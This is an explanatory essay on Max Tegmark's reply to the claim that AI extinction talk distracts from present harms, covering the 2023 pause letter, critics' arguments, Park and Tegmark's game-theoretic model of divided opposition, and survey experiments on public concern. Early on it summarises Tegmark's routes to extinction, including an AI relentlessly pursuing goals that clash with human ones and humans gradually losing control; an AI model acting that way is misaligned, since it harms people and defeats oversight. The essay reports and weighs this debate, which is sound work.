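# Max Tegmark's reply to the claim that AI extinction risk is a distraction

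## The claim that extinction talk distracts from present harms

Max Tegmark is a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that campaigns for limits on the most powerful artificial intelligence. He has long warned that AI could lead to human extinction. Since 2023, many researchers who study how AI affects people today have responded that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes, and that this suits the companies that build it. Tegmark replied that the companies gain when people worried about today's harms and people worried about extinction fight each other.

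Existential risk, or x-risk, is the risk of human extinction or of a catastrophe from which humanity never recovers. Present harms are those AI systems already cause, such as discrimination, surveillance, fraud and lost livelihoods. The AI ethics research and advocacy community focuses on present harms, while the AI safety community focuses on loss of control and catastrophe. Many people belong to both or to neither. VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement* reports that in 2023 Timnit Gebru, a prominent critic of extinction talk, signed a statement on AI harms together with researchers from Google DeepMind. Another signer cited a working group whose members wanted urgent attention for both present harms and uncertain future hazards.

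Tegmark's own account of the danger also links extinction to present harms. In June 2023 he spoke to Rudyard Griffiths (2023) before the Munk Debate, a public debate in Toronto on whether AI poses an existential threat, and described three routes to extinction. An AI might relentlessly pursue a goal that clashes with human ones, much as people wiped out species by clearing rainforest for money. A murderous person might give orders to an obedient system. Or companies, armies and governments might gradually hand over jobs and decisions to AI, because those that refuse lose out to those that don't, until humans have lost both control and their economic usefulness. That last route begins with lost jobs, which the ethics community counts as a present harm.

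### The pause letter and the extinction statement

The dispute became public in spring 2023. Eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable language model, Tegmark's organisation, the Future of Life Institute, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Its signers called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not. They asked whether humanity should develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". In the same paragraph they asked about machine-made propaganda and the automation of fulfilling jobs, and they later called for watermarks on synthetic media, independent audits, and liability for harm that AI causes. The institute counts 31,810 signatures.

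On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that calls reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sara Goudarzi (2023) reported more than 350 signatures that day. In Heaven's *How existential risk became the biggest meme in AI*, the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, says he and his colleagues avoided the phrase "existential risk" because it means different things to different people, even though many of them also worried about other risks. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also calls it crucial to address the harm people already feel.

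The statement was contentious because of who signed it. The signers included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI research, but also Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, the heads of companies racing to build the systems in question. Meta's leaders did not sign. Some signers were uneasy about their fellow signers. The security technologist Bruce Schneier signed the statement, but that October, in Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023), he criticised the "doomsaying" and the tech elite with enormous power to shape the conversation.

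### The critics' case in their own words

The pause letter's first footnote cites *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper about the risks of large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. The title compares such models to parrots that string words together by probability, without understanding them. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote the paper, did not welcome the citation and published a reply on 31 March.

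They agreed with parts of the letter. In a passage quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, they endorse watermarking, which they had proposed themselves, but complain that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadows such measures. In a longer passage that Axbom (2023) reposted, they call it dangerous to distract ourselves with a "fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse". They object partly to the language, arguing that talk of powerful digital minds leads people to imagine a sentient being behind the text and so to trust it uncritically. They argue that it also shifts blame away from the people who build these systems: "Accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders." Their alternative, summarised in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by DAIR (the research institute Gebru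 founded), is regulation aimed at transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices.

Margaret Mitchell put it more bluntly in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*: "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." "Ignoring" is not quite accurate, since the letter mentions propaganda, job losses and liability. But its central demand, a pause, applied to systems more powerful than any then on the market and would have left every deployed product running.

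Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation and a former Google employee who had organised protests there, took up the theme in May, after Hinton left Google to warn about AI. Hinton had said on CNN that Gebru's concerns were not as "existentially serious" as his own. In Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI's biggest risk isn't 'consciousness'*, Whittaker called it stunning that anyone could say this of harms that fall hardest on Black people, women, disabled people and precarious workers. She thinks the worst effect of the distraction is that it makes the public less aware that a handful of corporations control the technology and will decide whom it serves. Deborah Raji, who studies how to audit AI systems, made a more practical complaint in June, that the science-fiction story "distracts us from those tractable areas that we could start working on today".

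The argument appeared most prominently in a *Nature* editorial that same month, "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The journal's editors compared extinction talk to a magician's sleight of hand. They wrote that the image of AI as an all-powerful machine helps technology firms because "it encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry". They also said that such talk fuels a race between nations and lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion.

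In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) criticized the editors on the principle that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. He estimates that commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident per ten million flights, and treats that as a very crude upper limit on the risk anyone should accept when the whole species is at stake. To set the worry aside, the editors would have needed to be nearly certain that leading AI scientists such as Stuart Russell were wrong, and Price thinks they could not possibly have had the expertise for that. He is a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, so he is not neutral on the question. His principle is sound and counts against dismissing the risk, but it does not settle whether talking about the risk takes anything away from today's victims.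 Price himself grants that limited time and money force choices.

Other critics questioned the urgency of extinction risk. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) argues that a global priority should be urgent as well as important, and that in May 2023 the world still faced a pandemic, a war that made nuclear weapons an imminent threat, and a changing climate. It adds that if the executives who signed the statement truly believed that existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they should shut down their data centres at once. This challenges the executives more than the academics who signed. Even if the argument is right, it doesn't show that the statement took anything away from work on present harms.

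### Crowding out and company profit

Most of these texts switch freely between two claims. The distraction thesis is that attention to extinction risk reduces attention to present harms. The corporate-interest claim is that AI companies gain from extinction talk, whether or not they intend to.

The claim that extinction talk distracts from present harms doesn't depend on anyone intending to distract, since newspapers have limited space, foundations have limited money, and legislatures have limited days in session. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the technology industry, said in the institute's *Elon Musk and several other technologists call for a pause* that a focus on hypothetical, long-term risks distracts from the regulation and enforcement needed now. In October 2023, Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, objected to people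 minimising existing harms by calling hypothetical ones more important, because that "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention". Her objection is to the ranking, so it would not apply to someone who warns of extinction without belittling present harms. The sociologist Jenna Burrell told Heaven that warnings about a coming disaster also suggest that no serious harm has happened yet.

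Proponents of the corporate-interest claim describe at least three ways a company might benefit from talk of extinction. One is advertising. Before the Munk Debate, Griffiths suggested that AI scientists might have an inflated sense of their own importance. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, agreed that some believe their own speculations too strongly, then added that it is "great marketing to say that your AI system is powerful enough to destroy humanity". The remark is often repeated as an accusation of bad faith, but in Griffiths' transcript it follows an explanation that assumes the scientists are sincere.

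The other two concern regulation, and they conflict. *Nature*'s editors thought extinction talk weakens the case for regulating the industry. Amba Kak, in AI Now Institute's *AI Isn't Omnipotent. It's Janky*, likewise held that futuristic risks hide what really scares the companies, which is "Regulation today." The rival account is that the companies want regulation that shuts out smaller competitors, a form of regulatory capture. The Conversation's *No, AI probably won't kill us all* points to Altman's suggestion at White House meetings that the government license firms to train AI models. Emad Mostaque, then head of the smaller firm Stability AI, called licences "kinda moat", meaning a barrier that protects the market leaders. The two accounts could both be true if companies favour rules for future systems and resist rules for present products. Tech Policy Press' *Artificial Intelligence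 and the Ever-Receding Horizon of the Future* gives that reading some support, observing that in 2023 Altman signed the extinction statement around the time he suggested that planned EU rules on copyright, privacy and policing might drive OpenAI out of Europe. But one executive's remarks are weak evidence about an industry, and only the companies' wider lobbying could confirm the claim.

Either claim can hold without the other. A company might win investors with frightening talk while newspapers and lawmakers gave bias and fraud as much attention as before. Extinction talk might also crowd out present harms even if every AI company hated it. Emily Bender and Alex Hanna make both claims in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They say corporate laboratories misdirect regulators towards imaginary scenarios while wrongful arrests, deepfake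 pornography, wage theft by management software and discrimination in housing and health care continue. Evidence that these harms occur does not by itself show that extinction talk makes any of them worse.

Company leaders have also made the distraction claim. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the AI firm Cohere, called the extinction debate "an absurd use of our time", and Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, warned against letting speculation crowd out nearer challenges. If an argument is discredited by the interests of the people making it, the distraction claim is discredited too.

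Much of the dispute comes from a disagreement about whether the risk is real. Whittaker spoke of hypotheticals about a thing "largely kind of made up", and Bender and Hanna spoke of a fantasy. Anyone who holds that view will consider time spent on extinction wasted, whatever it displaces. People who think the danger is real face a trade-off between two groups of victims, and will want to know how large it is before giving anything up.

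### The argument, premise by premise

In 2025 a group of philosophers and social scientists tried to state the argument formally. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, drew on the *Nature* editorial, on reported remarks by Gebru and on a blog post by the philosopher David Thorstad. One of them, Risto Uuk, works at Tegmark's Future of Life Institute. Their reconstruction runs:

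1. Extinction talk has four effects: (a) more hype about AI and more investment in it; (b) technology executives dominate public discussion of AI policy while arguing for self-regulation; (c) AI companies frame public discussion around future risks; (d) political leaders focus their legislative proposals on future AI.
2. If extinction talk has these effects, it distracts from addressing the real harms AI causes today.

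The conclusion that extinction talk distracts from present harms follows from the two premises. Premise 1 is entirely factual, and each claim in it is true only if the thing it describes is happening and extinction talk is the cause. Premise 2 depends partly on what one is willing to call distraction, and partly on the factual question of whether attention to one kind of harm comes at the expense of attention to another.

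The philosophers attack both premises without singling out either as the weaker, and their most persistent complaint is about causation. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT explains both the investment and the alarm. They also think power and resources explain executives' prominence in policy debates better than extinction talk does, since tobacco and energy executives were prominent too and usually played risks down. They see little sign that companies' framing of AI risk draws attention away from present harms. For example, in February 2024 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called biased output from the company's image generator "unacceptable" and took the feature offline. Among politicians, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk from the largest models, while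 President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job displacement.

These replies vary in strength. The point about ChatGPT is persuasive because the product succeeded before the spring's warnings. The Pichai episode shows only that a company will respond to an embarrassing failure, and such a company could still talk about the distant future the rest of the time. Before Newsom could veto a bill on catastrophic risk, legislators had to spend part of a session writing, debating and passing it. That is a small example of what Buolamwini was concerned about, even if the same legislature also found time to deal with deepfakes.

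The reconstruction also has a gap. Effects (a) to (c) are about hype, executives and corporate framing, so the argument reaches the distraction thesis mostly through the corporate-interest claim. Myers West's version is more direct. It assumes only that attention is limited and that talk of extinction uses some of it, so it would still stand if all three effects were refuted.

Swoboda and colleagues answer that simpler version in their discussion of premise 2, where they argue that attention and resources are not always zero-sum. Worry about extinction can lead people to consider many routes to disaster, and rules against present harms may lower the larger risk too. *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, by Jan Brauner and Alan Chan in TIME, made a similar case that work on AI's current problems could help prevent extinction. Swoboda and colleagues concede, however, that extinction talk could cause some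 distraction. Someone worried about bias might fund the cleaning of training data, which someone worried about losing control of a future system might consider ineffective. On the evidence they had, they judge the distraction argument largely unsupported. Their evidence on public attention was one set of figures on search interest and funding, which they call suggestive.

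## Tegmark's reply and the game-theoretic model behind it

Swoboda and colleagues doubted that attention to one harm always comes at the expense of another. Tegmark (2023) hardly addressed that question in his first reply to the distraction thesis, *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, published in April 2023. He borrowed the plot of a satirical film in which scientists find an asteroid heading for Earth, but celebrity gossip, lobbyists and "asteroid denial" drown out their warning.

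### The asteroid

The essay goes through common responses to the rise of AI, including the claim that talking about superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human level, distracts from more pressing problems. Tegmark lists such problems, among them discrimination, mass surveillance, job losses, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mental health and threats to democracy, and writes, "I support more focus on all of them." But he compares avoiding the subject of superintelligence because of them to refusing to discuss an incoming asteroid because it distracts from climate change. If superintelligence wipes out humanity within decades, he writes, "all other risks will stop mattering".

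The comparison depends on how likely the impact is. In Tegmark's hypothetical, half of all astronomers give the asteroid at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction. He takes that figure from a survey in which half of AI researchers gave AI the same odds. Astronomers would base their estimate on tracking the asteroid's orbit, and others could check it, whereas the AI researchers were giving opinions about a technology nobody had yet built. In Griffiths' interviews before the Munk Debate, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, compared making superhuman AI safe in advance to making turbojets safe in 1930. Melanie Mitchell thought society too resilient for AI to threaten its existence.

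If Tegmark only wants to show that people should be free to discuss extinction, a 10% chance is far more than he needs. A one-in-a-million chance would be enough by Price's reasoning about aviation. This argument would answer *Nature*'s headline, but not Buolamwini's objection to ranking harms, since "all other risks will stop mattering" comes close to such a ranking. Tegmark can defend that claim only if extinction is substantially probable, which many of his critics deny.

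An asteroid's course also doesn't depend on what people say about it. If talk of extinction attracts investment in AI, as *Nature*'s editors argued, then warning about the danger brings it closer. The comparison with climate change doesn't address this problem.

Tegmark believes the leaders of AI companies have the best intentions but struggle to resist commercial and geopolitical pressure. He suggests that so few people mention superintelligence because companies fear regulation and researchers fear funding cuts. On this account, companies gain from silence about extinction, which is the opposite of the claim that talking about it serves their interests.

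By September he was more combative. In *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact* (Albergotti, 2023), he likened the spread of the belief that superintelligence is inevitable to "psychological warfare", and said lobbyists used fear of China to derail regulation. He also wanted companies to be liable when their systems kill many people or cause massive harm. He thought preventing "lesser disasters" now would build a culture of safety and gain time. People worried about present harms could support such liability too, although a biased hiring tool would be unlikely to meet his threshold.

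### Current and future victims

Tegmark made the full argument in *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment*, a paper he wrote with Peter Park, also of MIT's physics department, in October 2023 and revised with him that December. Park and Tegmark (2023) ask why people have done so little to resist AI that replaces human work. They blame disunity between current victims, such as the artists, actors and writers whose work AI is already replacing, and future victims, whose work it will replace later. Future victims underestimate the threat to themselves and so don't help current victims. People whom the economy no longer needs would probably lose their political bargaining power as well as their wages. Before the Munk Debate, Tegmark described the same process as one of his three routes to extinction.

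This reverses the distraction thesis. If future victims help only once they believe they too are in danger, then warnings about future dangers bring help to the people AI is harming now. By the same reasoning, companies gain by playing down future dangers, because current victims then fight alone.

Park and Tegmark illustrate this with a podcast remark by Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. Zuckerberg said that people already use AI tools to do harm, and that companies would have to deal with this whether or not there was also an existential crisis "sometime down the road". Park and Tegmark write that listeners could infer a false dichotomy between current and future harms. They may be right, but Zuckerberg allowed for both. A listener could equally hear an admission that present harms are the companies' responsibility, which Bender, Gebru and their co-authors had been demanding.

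Their other example concerns artists. In mid-2022, the image generator Midjourney produced promising but flawed pictures. A year later, according to Park and Tegmark, image generators had taken away many artists' income. They say that a "doctrine of downplaying hype about AI" had persuaded some artists to wait and see, and they reproduce a November 2022 post in which Emily Bender, a leading voice in AI ethics, advertised a podcast episode called "Is AI Art Actually Art?" The paper thus presents her as having contributed to artists' complacency.

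The evidence for that is thin. Whether machine-made pictures count as art is a different question from whether clients will buy them. The paper also includes a December 2022 post by an artist, DM Hemlock, who reported that some respected colleagues thought the fear was overblown. That fits the story better, but Hemlock doubted whether people could change anything, which is closer to despair than to complacency.

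### How the model works

The model begins with a conflict between a "pro-human movement", which wants to restrict AI to uses that assist people rather than replace them, and an "AI replacement movement". The pro-human movement has m parts and its opponent has n. The opponent's total strength is s times that of the pro-human movement. Strength combines money, people, public support and morale.

Each battle is between one part of the pro-human movement and one part of the opposing side. If the movement has total strength F, each of its m parts has strength F/m, and each of the n opposing parts has strength sF/n. The ratio of the opposing part's strength to the movement part's strength is x = sm/n, which gives the odds against the movement in a single battle. The movement's chance of winning that battle is 1/(1 + x).

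The battles then follow one another as in the gambler's ruin, a classic problem in probability about a player who keeps betting until he has either lost everything or won everything. The movement wins the conflict once it is n battles ahead and loses once it is m battles behind. Its overall chance of winning is

q = (1 − x^m) / (1 − x^(m+n)), where x ≠ 1.

If x = 1, each battle is even and q is m/(m + n).

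Splitting up therefore weakens each part of the movement, but it also means the opponent has to defeat more parts to win. Park and Tegmark prove that against a sufficiently strong opponent the weakening matters more, so complete unity gives the best chance of winning. The proof also covers versions of the model in which luck counts for more or less, and in which attackers or defenders have an advantage.

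The next step is to ask whether members would choose to unite. Suppose the movement has m0 parts and could merge into a smaller number, m1. Each member pays a one-off cost c for the merger, and any member can veto it. If the movement wins, each member receives a benefit b in every later period. Members discount the future at a rate r: the higher r is, the less a later benefit counts today. Added up over all future periods, victory is worth b/(e^r − 1). A self-interested member refuses to unite when

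(b/c) × (q(m1) − q(m0)) / (e^r − 1) < 1.

Members refuse when the extra chance of winning, multiplied by what victory is worth to them, is less than the cost. Park and Tegmark derive five causes of disunity from this inequality and match each to remarks by people in the AI industry.

| Cause | In the model | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Myopia | r is high, so the member cares little about the future | Zuckerberg's podcast remark |
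| Naivety | The member underestimates b relative to c | LeCun: humans will remain the "apex species" |
| Collaborationism | b is negative, because the member expects to gain if the opponent wins | Rich Sutton, an AI researcher: people should embrace succession by AI |
| Defeatism | The member overestimates s, so the cause looks hopeless with or without unity | Altman: AI will "most likely lead to the end of the world" |
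| Complacency | The member underestimates s, so victory looks safe with or without unity | Andrew Ng, co-founder of Google Brain: like worrying about "overpopulation on Mars" |

### A worked example

The table shows the movement's chances against an opponent divided into ten parts (n = 10), when the opponent is four times as strong as the movement (s = 4) and when they are equally strong (s = 1).

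| Parts in the movement (m) | One battle, s = 4 | Whole conflict (q), s = 4 | One battle, s = 1 | Whole conflict (q), s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.600 | 0.91 | 0.900 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.387 | 0.83 | 0.960 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.075 | 0.77 | 0.973 |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.008 | 0.71 | 0.974 |

Unity is clearly best against the stronger opponent, and a movement in three parts has almost no chance of winning. Against an equal opponent, four parts do better than one. A united movement at s = 4 and a four-part movement at s = 1 both have a 71% chance of winning each battle, but the united movement has a 60% chance of winning the whole conflict and the four-part movement has a 97% chance. The united movement loses the conflict if it loses the first battle, while the four-part movement can fall three battles behind and still win. With ten opposing parts, complete unity is best only when s is above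 about 2.5.

Suppose a movement facing s = 4 has two parts and could merge into one. The merger raises its chance of winning by about 0.21. For a patient member with r = 0.05, victory is worth about 19.5 times b, so merging is worthwhile if b/c exceeds about 0.24. For an impatient member with r = 0.5, victory is worth only about 1.5 times b, so b/c must exceed about 3.0.

A member who believes that s is 1 would think the same merger lowers the movement's chance from 0.96 to 0.90, and would refuse it even if it required no sacrifice. Park and Tegmark would call that member complacent, but the refusal is a mistake only if the belief is wrong, and the two sides dispute, among other things, how strong AI will be. Park and Tegmark justify a high s by pointing to the industry's resources and research suggesting that AI will keep improving. Someone who thinks AI is overhyped will reject the forecast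 but might well accept the point about resources. Whittaker, for example, considers the power of a handful of corporations the main problem. Because s combines the companies' power with the technology's, she could agree that s is high without believing in superintelligence.

### From workers to researchers and campaigners

The model is about people who lose their jobs at different times, such as an illustrator and a lawyer who may face the same threat a few years apart. AI ethics researchers and extinction campaigners, by contrast, mostly speak on behalf of victims, and they disagree about who the victims will be. A man's arrest because of a faulty face match and humanity's loss of control over its machines are not obviously the same threat, and solving one problem could leave the other untouched.

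If the analogy holds, people worried about extinction correspond to the future victims. Everyone incurs c in the equations, but throughout the paper the reluctant party is the future victim, who ought to make sacrifices now for people already in trouble. In the dispute over AI, that would mean extinction campaigners putting money and effort into the fight against fraud, surveillance and lost livelihoods, which the critics might welcome.

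For an ethics researcher, uniting could mean lending her name to claims she thinks are false. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, report that some people in AI ethics first want the other side to acknowledge that extinction talk benefits technology companies, whether or not the danger is real. If it does benefit them, an alliance built around extinction would strengthen the opponent. The model omits this effect because it holds s fixed whatever the movement says. In the worked example, a merger that also raised s from 4 to above about 6.2 would leave the movement worse off.

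Cooperation can also be much looser than a merger. Bristow and colleagues point to joint open letters on bringing general-purpose AI under the EU's AI Act, restricting non-consensual deepfakes and protecting independent evaluators. Signers didn't have to agree about extinction, and nobody outside the group could veto the letters.

The paper's most relevant success story is the 2023 Hollywood strikes. The Writers Guild of America won significant protections against AI after 146 days, and the actors' union, which had joined the strike, reached its own deal soon afterwards. Park and Tegmark credit the writers' urgency and quote Justine Bateman, a member of both unions, who warned that in three years they would no longer have such leverage. The two threatened groups stood together and both gained, but neither had to settle a dispute about extinction first. Park and Tegmark also treat the studios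 as future victims who failed to see that AI companies would take their business, which stretches the category, since the writers were striking against the studios.

### Do companies divide their critics?

Park and Tegmark cite packaging and plastics as evidence that industries divide their opponents. The packaging industry and associates such as Coca-Cola created Keep America Beautiful, whose advertisements presented waste as a matter of individual behaviour. A plastics trade association set up the Council for Solid Waste Solutions to promote recycling, although scientists had warned executives in 1973 that sorting plastic was "infeasible". Park and Tegmark argue that both campaigns split environmentalists who wanted to clean up or recycle now from those who saw this as a distraction from producing less.

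In both cases the industry promoted the immediate problem over the larger one. That fits Tegmark's reading of Zuckerberg, whereas *Nature*'s editors thought AI companies gained from promoting the larger problem over the immediate one. But the critics could cite the same history. The packaging firms shifted blame away from producers, and Bender, Gebru and their co-authors say that talk of powerful digital minds shifts blame away from the people who build AI. The packaging and plastics cases also rest on a record of who founded the groups, and Park and Tegmark offer no comparable evidence for AI companies.

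Their military cases are even weaker evidence about AI. Napoleon, with 38,000 troops, beat 52,000 Piedmontese and Austrians by separating them. In North Africa, 36,000 British troops routed an Italian force four times as large whose positions were too far apart to support one another. The third case is the Ottoman defeat in the First Balkan War. The divided side lost in all three, but a fair test would also count divided coalitions that won.

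Among the executives' remarks, a dismissal such as Ng's counts as divisive because it makes people complacent, and a prediction of doom such as Altman's counts because it makes them defeatist. Perhaps the only thing an executive could say about AI's dangers that would count against the theory is that the threat is serious and people can reduce it. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had signed a statement to that effect five months earlier, the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, but the table of remarks leaves it out. By the model's logic, their signatures should have helped to unite the movement.

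Some of the remarks don't fit well with a public campaign. Ng made his quip in 2016, and Larry Page's lack of concern about machines surpassing humans comes from a biographer's account of an argument with Elon Musk. People outside the companies also play down the danger, as Mitchell's interview shows. A better test would be to draw a random sample of executives' statements, have people who don't know the theory classify them, and compare the results with statements by academics outside the industry. Park and Tegmark concede that the remarks don't prove an intent to divide, and say only that the remarks strengthen the case for further investigation.

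### Was there ever one movement?

Emily Bender objects to the idea of a split between AI ethics and AI safety. In her July 2023 essay "Talking about a 'schism' is ahistorical", which Bristow and colleagues cite, she argues that the two were never united.

The history largely supports her. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) traces AI safety to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who were concerned with existential risk from machines with human-level intelligence or beyond. AI ethics, by contrast, grew out of work on algorithmic bias and the social study of technology.

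Roytburg and Miller, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured the separation between safety and ethics researchers in 6,442 conference papers from 2020 to 2025. They sorted authors by the keywords in their papers and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one community. Only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were within five co-authorship links of each other, compared with 21.5% when the labels were shuffled at random. The gap is real but modest, and about half of the authors with at least two papers had a mixed record. Co-authorship also doesn't measure hostility. Researchers in different specialties, such as heart surgeons and dermatologists, seldom write papers together even when no third party is keeping them apart.

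A defender of Tegmark can answer that the model doesn't assume the parts were ever united. It starts with however many parts exist and can be used to test whether they would do better together. Piedmont and Austria were separate states before Napoleon attacked them, and he still gained by keeping their armies apart. This answer supports the advice to unite but weakens the accusation. If the two communities began apart and still disagree about how likely AI is to escape human control, a disagreement Bristow and colleagues consider a root of the conflict, then companies may profit from a division they did little to create. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) similarly concludes that financial interests and rivalry contribute to the divide, but that blaming them alone would be simplistic.

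Tegmark counts Bender and her co-host Alex Hanna as part of his own divided movement, but they show no interest in an alliance and would consider him an opponent. They told KQED that AI's boosters and its doomsayers are two sides of the same coin. When Senator Bernie Sanders hosted a panel on AI's existential threat with Tegmark among the speakers, *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole* (Bender and Hanna, 2026) presented it as the latest step in the senator's "descent into doomerism".

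## Whether extinction talk reduces concern about present harms

If extinction talk distracts from present harms, people who hear more of it should worry less about discrimination, fraud and lost jobs. Park and Tegmark argue that people help today's victims only once they feel threatened themselves. If that is right, hearing about extinction should make people worry more about these harms, or at least no less.

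### Three experiments with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the first prediction in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They balanced the samples by ideology and gender, and nobody took part twice.

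In each experiment, one group read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about immediate harms, a third about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the tone consistent across groups, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*. Participants then rated statements about existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. Depending on the experiment, they judged whether AI could cause an outcome (capability), how probable it was within ten years (likelihood), and how much it would matter (impact).

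The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the ratings. The researchers adjusted the P values for the many hypotheses they tested. A low value means chance alone would rarely produce such a result.

| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risks: capability | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
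| Immediate risks: capability | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Immediate risks: likelihood | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Immediate risks: impact | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but concern about immediate harms mostly stayed the same or rose slightly. In June, participants in every group still considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, and rated the two as about equal in impact.

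The exception is that in May, people who had read about extinction expected immediate harms to have less impact. This result narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance and did not recur in June. The June figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which makes a large drop unlikely among those participants. But the two estimates differ by half a point, more than chance would usually produce. Half of the May participants were British, and none of the June participants were. Each person in May also rated only one randomly chosen statement of each kind, while everyone in June rated them all. Another experiment in Britain would help to resolve the discrepancy.

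Some readers have overstated the results. The commentary *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* calls them "rather definitive" and infers that warnings about extinction clearly increase concern about immediate risks. After adjustment, only the February result supports that, and Hoes and Gilardi later realised that their February question might have mixed up likelihood and impact. They conclude only that they found no consistent evidence of distraction. In a University of Zurich announcement, Hoes says that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

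The ratings also didn't force the trade-off that critics fear, since a participant could give both kinds of harm ten out of ten. Hoes and Gilardi also had people rank the risks, invited them to sign a petition for responsible AI and asked about their support for AI policies. These measures are closer to political behaviour, but in their article they judge the distraction thesis only on capability, likelihood and impact. Participants also read only five headlines in one sitting, which is a weak substitute for months of news coverage.

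No independent team seems to have repeated the experiments, and no later experiment seems to contradict them. The closest study is *From Catastrophic to Concrete* by Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), which tested messages on 1,063 people. They argue that campaigns centred on extinction have failed to achieve lasting public mobilisation, and that concern rises when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. Several of them work for organisations that campaign on AI, so they have a practical interest in what persuades people. They compared messages with one another but did not test whether one message displaces another. If extinction messages are as unpersuasive as they think, though, those messages probably draw little concern away from present harms.

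### Newsrooms, searches and donors

Newspapers and foundations may have to choose between subjects even if individuals don't. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* reproduces remarks on the experiments by Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who had once accepted the distraction thesis. He distinguishes individual opinion from the advocacy coalitions that influence policy, and says he was wrong about both. He thinks the safety and ethics coalitions have often benefited from each other since President Biden's 2023 executive order, "despite their general unwillingness to work together". He is credible because he was conceding a point against his own side, but he offered no measurements to support his judgement.

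An early attempt to find such measurements, from December 2023, drew on evidence about policy, Google searches, social media, funding and environmentalism. The search data began in January 2022 and covered the surge of interest in extinction in spring 2023. A simple statistical model controlled for general interest in AI, which could drive searches for both extinction and present harms. When interest in extinction rose by one standard deviation, interest in the Algorithmic Justice League rose by 0.3 and in Emily Bender by 0.4. Interest in copyright fell by 0.3 and in "AI ethics" by 0.1, and most other topics showed no clear effect. The model assumes that nothing else affected both kinds of search, which is hard to believe because new AI products appeared every few weeks that spring.

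Several critics of extinction talk, including Bender and Meredith Whittaker, also gained Twitter followers faster during and after that spring. This is limited evidence of greater concern about present harms, because a public dispute can make its participants better known without making people think more about problems such as wrongful arrests.

Donors also kept funding the critics. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, compared with $0.57 million over five years in 2021. It gave DAIR, Timnit Gebru's institute, $1.1 million over two years, after an earlier grant of $1 million over three years. That November, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. These sums rule out a sudden collapse in funding, but they can't show what the organisations would have received if nobody had mentioned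 extinction, and they come too early to reflect a slow change in foundations' priorities.

The comparison with environmentalism is inconclusive. Exposure to polluted air fell in richer countries during a decade of growing alarm about climate change, but it might have fallen faster without that alarm. Few environmentalists doubt that climate change is real, whereas many AI ethics researchers doubt the extinction risk, so those researchers have more reason to resent the time spent on it.

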